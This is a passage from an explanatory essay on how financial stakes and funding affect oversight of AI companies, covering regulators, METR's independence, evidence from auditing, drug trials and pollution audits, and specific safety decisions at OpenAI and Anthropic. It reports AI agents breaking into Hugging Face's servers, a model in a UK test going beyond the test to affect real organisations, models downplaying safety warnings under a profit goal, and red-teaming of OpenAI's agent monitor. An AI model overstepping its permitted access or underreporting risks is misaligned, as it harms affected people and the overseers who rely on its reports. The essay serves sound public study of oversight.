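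The best reply is that a government bears more of the harm than a shareholder does, so its interests are closer to everyone's. In the hypothetical release described earlier, the owners would accept a risk of disaster of up to 5.7%, while society should accept at most 0.8%. Suppose half of the $400 billion gain and a quarter of the $50 trillion loss fall on the country where the company is based. A government that cares only about its own citizens would weigh $200 billion against $12.5 trillion and accept a risk of up to 1.6%. That is twice what society should accept, but much less than the owners would.

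This assumes a government that looks after all of its citizens. A government that cared mainly about military power could be more reckless than any company, and it would be harder to sue. International control would reduce the influence of each country's motives, which is part of the appeal of a shared laboratory, but judging by the history of the 1946 plan, it is hard to achieve.

Bengio wants democracies to jointly make rules that bind every company, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. But in his October letter, he did not expect enough regulation to arrive in time.

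### Regulators and attorneys general

A regulator can be much cheaper than a laboratory because it does not need to build anything, and it can bind every company at once. In October 2026 Bengio, his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and some 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and wanted companies to make breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). No such body exists. Existing rules come from individual governments and vary widely in strength.

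California's law SB 53 requires large frontier companies to publish a safety policy. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy, but leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act is much stricter as written. Its maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue would be about $2 billion. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents and test models itself.

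A large fine does little if nobody can prove the violation. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, warns that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards, and says private nonprofits have stepped in to help. A $500,000 grant from the charity pays the research group FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. In an earlier test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. By the charity's account, Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI had no legal power over Google, so publicity or embarrassment apparently prompted the change.

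State attorneys general have more legal power than such groups, and they do not need a company's permission to use it. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over nonprofits to impose conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. They have less power over Google or Meta, which have no charitable purpose to enforce. They also have few AI specialists and usually act after something has gone wrong.

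### Who pays the evaluators

Private evaluators therefore do much of the detailed checking. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, which it calls significant. Most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract to advise the EU AI Office. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them, which suggests why refusing the companies' money matters.

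Evaluating AI systems costs much less than building them, so even a large expansion of outside evaluation would cost the industry very little. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is about nine hours of Anthropic's payments.

Donors can have conflicts of interest too, and many of those who pay for AI safety work grew rich in technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested in it. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is Tallinn. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Funders* that Coefficient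 Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026.

Suppose a donor still holds $1 billion of Anthropic's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million. A damning report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the gift. The donor might then stop giving, and the evaluator might soften its next report to keep the donation. An evaluator with many donors can keep operating if one leaves, so the fraction of the budget each donor provides matters more than the donor's wealth.

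There does not appear to be a public case of this from 2026. More likely, a donor who considers Anthropic the least bad AI company will tend to choose evaluators who agree, without anyone applying pressure. That effect would be very hard to detect.

METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule on its website doesn't mention investors or former employees, and that gap will matter more as former Anthropic employees sell their shares. If Anthropic's employees eventually gave 0.1% of their roughly $235 billion to AI evaluators, they would be giving more than three times what METR raised in those six months. Evaluators who refuse this money will have to compete with others who accept it.

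A levy would avoid the problem. If regulators collected 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, they would raise about $68 million a year. An office with no link to the company could choose which inspectors to pay with that money, so the company would fund its own inspection but could not reward an inspector for being lenient.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's August claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because its safeguards or training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not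 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

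On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But it can require them to remove sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

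Three weeks later METR published its first results from this closer access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers saw less of the evidence than before. Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on the removed evidence.

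| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | An internal risk report | Extensive internal data |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto or redact | Could redact |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic's reason is serious, because a leaked AI research technique can speed up the whole race. But the same cuts also protect its commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive counted. Outsiders now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, though METR at least has no financial stake in the outcome.

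METR did use its position to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Crossing a threshold can bring extra safety rules, so Anthropic would not have wanted to pay for this finding. It is the best evidence so far that METR's donors and friendships have not stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic, though METR has agreed with the company on the overall level of risk each time.

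Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would have to step aside. METR is also small, and has six people at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. METR has said in the past that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

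Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. METR works at Anthropic only because the company allows it. The other evaluators that Anthropic named also raise questions about independence. One of them, Accenture, is a consultancy that has a business partnership with the company.

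Having no financial stake does not make an overseer competent. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no stake in Anthropic, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on the incident and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

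### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides disagree about why.

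OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter from the three, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned in the letter that the company's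 communications about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. Companies have reason to guard what they share. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

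But Korbak's colleagues can become more careful without knowing who was right. An employee who has millions of dollars in unvested shares and is unsure whether an answer is allowed will probably say less to METR next time, and METR may never learn what it missed. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, especially if someone outside the company decided whether an employee had broken them.

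OpenAI continued to give METR access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A company that wants to look trustworthy has some reason to keep letting evaluators in, because ending their access would attract bad publicity. That reason is weakest when the evaluators are about to find something that would harm the company more than the publicity would.

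A legal right of access would remove the company's choice. The EU AI Office already has such a right for models sold in Europe, and could use it even if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped giving METR access. It would then need people who could understand what the companies handed over, and for now it relies partly on METR for that expertise.

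## Whether a financial stake bends judgement: evidence from other fields

METR's critics worry that friendship could soften its reports, and critics of AI companies worry that owning shares could lead executives to interpret safety tests too leniently. Nobody has tested either worry directly. Testing the second would mean giving shares to a random half of the people who run AI companies and watching what they release. But researchers have made similar comparisons in lawsuits, auditing, medicine and pollution control.

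### Litigants and auditors

In a series of experiments in the 1990s, pairs of students acted out a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages. They earned money or course credit for a close guess, so they had a reason to be accurate. Students playing the plaintiff still guessed almost twice as much as those playing the defendant (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*).

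This is good evidence of sincere bias, because a student who deliberately skewed the guess would have been worse off. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also found it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Warning the students about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to suffer from it but seemed to think they were immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues had about half of 49 pairs of business students do this before they guessed. Among the pairs who made no list, the average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783, and 35% failed to settle. Among the pairs who made one, the gap was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle.

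An AI company could easily copy this by having the executives who favour a release write down the best reasons to think the model is dangerous. The exercise might help them less than it helped the students, who had all the evidence in front of them, because an executive cannot list a danger that nobody has thought of.

Professionals show similar biases. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told they were working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they were working for the investor. The difference was modest, but nobody's pay depended on the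 answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

A second experiment tested the effect of loyalty separately from that of money. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then gave the experimenters a private estimate of its value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

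Some of these advisers were paid a flat fee, some were paid according to the sale price, and some could hope for more business from their client. The type of pay made no measurable difference to their private estimates. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of money. But the advisers on a flat fee also made estimates that favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it.

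That result complicates the case for disinterested overseers. A trustee without shares may still favour the company if she feels that she works for it, so it matters who appoints her and whom she thinks she serves. Keeping overseers at a distance from the company might help. In a third experiment, where every adviser had a flat fee, those who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by about $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for those who did. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to watch for bias in evaluators who work inside an AI company for months.

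The advisers knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right.

The head of an AI company might die from her own mistake, a risk no student or auditor in these experiments faced. Fear of death should deter her from gambling knowingly, but it does less to correct a sincere bias, because she can only fear the risk she sees. Suppose she would refuse any release with more than a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a neutral reader of the test results would put the chance at 3% and she honestly puts it at 0.5%, she will go ahead and feel safe. The danger might make her read the results more carefully. Bonuses for accuracy were meant to have that effect in the experiments and did not remove the bias, though a few dollars is a much weaker incentive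 than survival.

In another respect, the experiments probably understate the problem. A litigant who keeps losing in court could eventually learn to expect less, although Babcock and colleagues suspect that most would blame unfair judges first. An executive who misjudges a catastrophic risk may have no chance to learn from the mistake.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Companies that sell shares to the public already disclose a lot. For example, anyone can read in Anthropic's prospectus how many shares its founders own.

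Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effects of disclosing a conflict of interest. Volunteers guessed how much money was in a jar, with help from advisers who had looked at it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

An example with invented numbers shows how disclosure could leave the guesser worse off. A jar holds $18. An adviser who doesn't disclose her conflict of interest says $20, and the guesser believes her. If she has to disclose it, she says $24. The guesser now knows that she wants a high number, so he takes off $2 and guesses $22.

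Cain and colleagues found that people did not discount biased advice as much as they should have, and that advisers exaggerated more once they had disclosed a conflict of interest. Some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, while others may have felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The same three researchers examined both motives in later studies, described in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

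Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins. They too warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Some other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. They think it is less useful in medicine, where much of the bias is unintentional and doctors sound sincere because they believe their own advice.

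The same difficulty applies to an AI company's statements about safety. A reader who learns that a founder owns $20 billion of shares knows which way the founder might be biased but not how strongly, and cannot check against another company's tests of the same model. Disclosure still helps regulators and journalists decide where to look, but it gives the public little help in correcting for the bias.

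People can also be biased about conflict-of-interest rules themselves. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that physicians and financial planners showed motivated bias when they judged such rules for their own fields. Loewenstein, one of the researchers, pointed out that medicine and finance have generally made their own rules. AI companies also write most of their own safety policies.

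### Drug trials that the manufacturer pays for

Medicine has the largest body of evidence from real decisions. Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and researchers have spent decades comparing these trials with other trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers. Those papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

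Company-funded trials were 27% more likely than other trials to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. The company-funded trials did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and were better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A regulator relying on a checklist of good methods would have missed this problem.

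The size of the company's role may matter. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92.1% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1% of those funded partly by industry.

Not every review finds a difference. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* looked at 67 trials of bacteria and fibres added to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But only 11 of those trials had clearly independent funding. Seven of the 11 (64%) had positive conclusions, compared with 80% of the company trials. With so few independent trials, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

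A bigger problem with all these comparisons is that companies may choose to test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) got around this by looking at trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three trials that someone else paid for.

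Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in Oostrom's data, a drug looked 49% more effective in trials its maker had paid for. These trials used similar doses and patients to other trials, and Oostrom found little sign that companies had designed them to favour their products. The main cause was that trials with disappointing results were less likely to be published if the drug's maker had paid for them. Oostrom roughly estimates that unpublished trials explain between 50% and 90% of the effect, depending on how many there are.

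Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the company that makes one of them runs six honest trials comparing the two. Its drug wins three and loses three. If the company publishes the three wins and one of the losses, doctors see a drug that wins three times out of four, even though none of the published trials is false. This looks more like knowingly trading accuracy for profit than a sincere bias, although a manager who shelves a disappointing trial may really believe that something went wrong with it.

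The finding applies well to what AI companies tell outsiders. A developer can run many safety tests on one model and choose which to describe, and Anthropic has already removed evidence that METR's readers would otherwise have seen. The finding is much weaker evidence of what executives conclude when they have seen all the results.

Reforms in medicine left sponsors in place. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled, which made bad results harder to hide. The sponsor's advantage then shrank, but other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not fully explain the change. According to Drug Discovery News, Oostrom recommends requiring publication of all results instead of banning company funding, because the trials need the industry's money.

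AI companies could make a similar bargain. Investors would keep paying for the models, but developers would have to register their tests for dangerous abilities in advance and report every result, at least to a regulator. That would deal with selective reporting, and people who own shares would still make the decision.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of removing a conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose any certified firm. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants and worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for them.

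Audits under the old system were largely fictitious. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so they had presumably made up some of the numbers. They reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, a common air pollutant. When independent inspectors measured the same chimneys, 59% were over it. The auditors and factories mostly knew what they were doing, and both they and the regulator told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

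The experiment made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price;
- inspectors from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, and the table shows how many particle readings fell suspiciously close to the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

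| Readings just under the limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to independent inspectors | 19% | 14% |

Average pollution at the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest but useful drop. Almost all of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. A few plants with extreme readings made the estimate larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the drop was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

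This supports taking the choice and payment of evaluators away from AI companies. But the experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the result, and by the second year the auditors had a financial stake in being accurate. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The pollution they reported jumped when these bonuses began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped in addition to the other changes, and an overseer with no financial stake would lack that incentive.

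Bonuses for accuracy need a right answer that someone can check soon. In Gujarat, an inspector typically went back to the same chimney about ten days later. If an evaluator says a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second inspector could not tell whether the true figure was 5%. A regulator could still check narrower findings, for example by sending a second team to look for dangerous abilities that the first had reported absent.

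Honest audits also mattered because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. METR can publish an unfavourable report about an AI company but has no power to cut off electricity to the company's data centres.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Studies of care homes and hospitals are more relevant to who should own an AI company. Nobody assigns owners to these institutions at random, so the most useful studies follow those that change owners.

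Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that did not. The converted hospitals improved their finances, but their death rates and quality of care did not change measurably relative to the others.

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their value and sell them, usually within several years. They estimated that going to one of these homes raised short-stay patients' risk of death by 11%. Nurse staffing also declined. Because patients don't choose homes at random, the mortality estimate relies on their tendency to go to a nearby home, whoever owns it.

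Most American nursing homes were already run for profit, so the second study is largely about a stronger profit motive and a shorter deadline. Together, the two studies suggest that an owner's legal form matters less than how badly and how soon it needs a return. If so, the pressure on an AI company would depend partly on when it must next raise money.

Neither study shows whether managers knew they were putting patients at risk. They might have traded care for money deliberately, or the standard might have slipped as new owners replaced staff and each cut made the next seem normal. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this kind of gradual drift "moral seduction". They argue that professionals in the accounting scandals of the early 2000s were often unaware of how far conflicts of interest had compromised them. Such drift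 takes years and is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for sincere bias.

Hospitals are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Deaths in hospital are frequent enough for regulators, insurers and lawyers to count and compare, which may be why conversion did so little harm.

### Language models with a profit goal

Companies increasingly ask language models to read reports and decide what deserves a manager's attention. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, September 2026) tested whether a profit goal changes what the models pass on. Eight models from eight developers acted as an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that this was still below the number that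 required telling the board.

In some of the experiment's 3,600 runs, the models were also instructed to maximise the company's profitability and told that they would be judged on avoiding both false alarms and missed risks. These instructions included no request to play anything down. The models recommended telling the board 74.4% of the time without the instructions and 60.5% of the time with them. The share of answers that dismissed the risk was 6.8 percentage points higher with the instructions.

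The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of runs, but they rated it as less severe when they had a profit goal. With that goal, their written reasoning also used financial arguments to dismiss the risk in 36.1% of runs, compared with 24.2%, and less often pointed out that an accident would be expensive.

So compares this with sincere bias in people. But a language model owns no shares and may just be following instructions. In reply, So argues that an equally forceful instruction to put safety first made no difference, whereas one would expect a model that was simply obeying to follow that instruction too. However, every prompt already contained a company policy of telling the board about worrying safety trends, so a further instruction about safety may have added little.

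Goals other than profit had a similar effect. In a follow-up with four of the models, a goal of maximising efficiency or growth increased risk-dismissing answers by 9.7 points, while a bare profit goal increased them by 8.3. Even asking for "sound business judgment" increased them by 7.2. A nonprofit that told its models to be efficient might therefore have the same problem.

The effect has limits. All the warnings were borderline, so a more relaxed answer was not necessarily wrong. When the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm. Three of the eight models, made by Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, hardly responded to the profit goal. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. In a preliminary test, one of the most susceptible models became almost as cautious with the profit goal as without it when it had more time to reason.

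The experiment cannot show how people would decide if their own lives were at risk, but it is relevant to what they would know when they decided. If a model leaves a borderline warning out of its report, the directors may never see it, whether or not they own shares.

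## Whether money has changed safety decisions at AI companies

Researchers can give a language model the same warning with and without a profit goal and compare the answers, but nobody can repeat a decision at OpenAI or Anthropic with the shares taken away. Outsiders have only the decisions themselves, the companies' explanations, and some documents made public by journalists and lawsuits. For each decision, it helps to ask who gained from it, and whether fear of a rival or an honest judgement would have led to the same choice.

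### Shares at risk for criticism

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose even their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the employees' open letter the following month, refused to sign, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

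Many companies pay departing staff not to criticise them, usually by offering something extra, such as a few months' salary. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which staff already had. Suppose a researcher leaves with $2 million of vested equity and thinks the company tested a model badly. Under the agreement, she could lose that equity if she said so in public.

Altman apologised, writing that he had not known about the clause but should have, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to do so. The signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long documents without reading every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise.

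Rivalry explains little about the clause, because separate confidentiality rules already protected OpenAI's technical secrets and a complaint about safety testing would not have helped Google build a better model. The clause might have come from an aggressive lawyer's template, without anyone having thought about safety. Anthropic had used a milder version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism of the company, and said it was removing those terms.

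In this case, the money put pressure on employees, who had something to lose by speaking, rather than changing how executives interpreted a safety test. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet because of it. Even a board of directors that owned no shares would have heard less from employees than it should have.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

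Fortune reported the following May, citing about half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, that the team never came close to getting this and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a share of only the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's supply had later quadrupled, the promised chips would have been 5% of the total.

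ChatGPT's paying customers also needed those chips, so the company made money by keeping them. But OpenAI's researchers wanted them too, to train the next model before Google did. A manager with no shares might have thought Superalignment's experiments were not worth the cost. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which can't have helped the team's requests. Any of these could explain the refusals, but they don't explain as well why OpenAI made the promise in public and then let it lapse without announcing a change.

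The closure of a safety team is weaker evidence than an unmet promise, since its members can continue the work elsewhere. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that grades OpenAI on the year after its restructuring, lists four safety teams closed in roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI described the end of Mission Alignment as a routine reorganisation and moved its staff to other teams. The closure of Preparedness looks worse because, according to the page, it came just before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

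The same page accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission, based on the company's tax returns. Older returns described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the return for 2024 left out "safely". But OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already stated the mission without that word, though its next sentence promised to build safe AGI. The change in wording is poor evidence of how the company tests its models.

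### Weeks of testing instead of months

In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for the most serious dangers, according to The Washington Post. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but now gave some only a few days with a new model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

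OpenAI's reply is plausible for dangers that testers already know about. A program can ask a model 10,000 questions about nerve agents overnight, which a person could not do in months. The reply is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought of, because people usually find those by using a model for a long time. To settle the matter, someone would have to test the same models for another six months and see what the short tests missed.

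OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. A week's delay would have lost OpenAI few sales, but Google would have made headlines first. The timing looks like rivalry, although headlines also attract customers and investors. The Financial Times likewise blamed competition for the shorter tests.

### Brockman's journal and Altman's investments

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 produced much more direct evidence about motives. In private notes from September 2017, Brockman had asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Newsday (2026) reports that he told the court his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, and that he had invested none of his own money. That stake is about 3.5% of the company at its valuation of $852 billion. Each 1% rise in OpenAI's value adds about $300 million to his wealth.

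In another entry, from November 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. OpenAI responds that Musk quoted the notes selectively and had himself agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company.

Few executives leave a written record of wanting to be rich, so the notes are valuable evidence that Brockman was thinking about money before he had any shares. They do not show that he would have chosen differently if he had not wanted to be rich, since Musk, who already had billions, reached the same conclusion about donations. The notes also concern how to finance OpenAI rather than whether a particular model was safe to release, and OpenAI had no product at the time.

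Altman told American senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when it restructured in 2025, but he has invested in many companies that sell to it. OpenAI's lawyers had to disclose these holdings for the trial, and *OpenAI Report Card* puts them at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies. The biggest is a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion start-up from which OpenAI has discussed buying electricity. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, also own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract.

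If an OpenAI contract raised Helion's value by 10%, Altman would gain about $170 million without owning any OpenAI shares. The gain would come from OpenAI growing and needing more electricity, not from any one launch. Training bigger models sooner also makes a company grow and need more electricity.

Altman stepped down as Helion's chairman in March 2026, when Helion and OpenAI were exploring a deal. Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, had told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that Altman was open about his investments and that the company had a process for handling conflicts. Taylor also has a potential conflict, because he runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

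Altman can protect OpenAI from overpaying for electricity by stepping aside and letting somebody else negotiate the price. The wider conflict remains, because he still helps decide how fast OpenAI grows and therefore how much electricity it needs. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the financial regulator to look into his dealings. Neither step is a finding against him, and his holdings alone do not connect him to a bad safety decision.

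### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities got ahead of the safety measures it could put in place. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 version. According to Time, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

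Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone. He denied that the change was a U-turn. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, thought it showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the company's plans to publish more about its risks, but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

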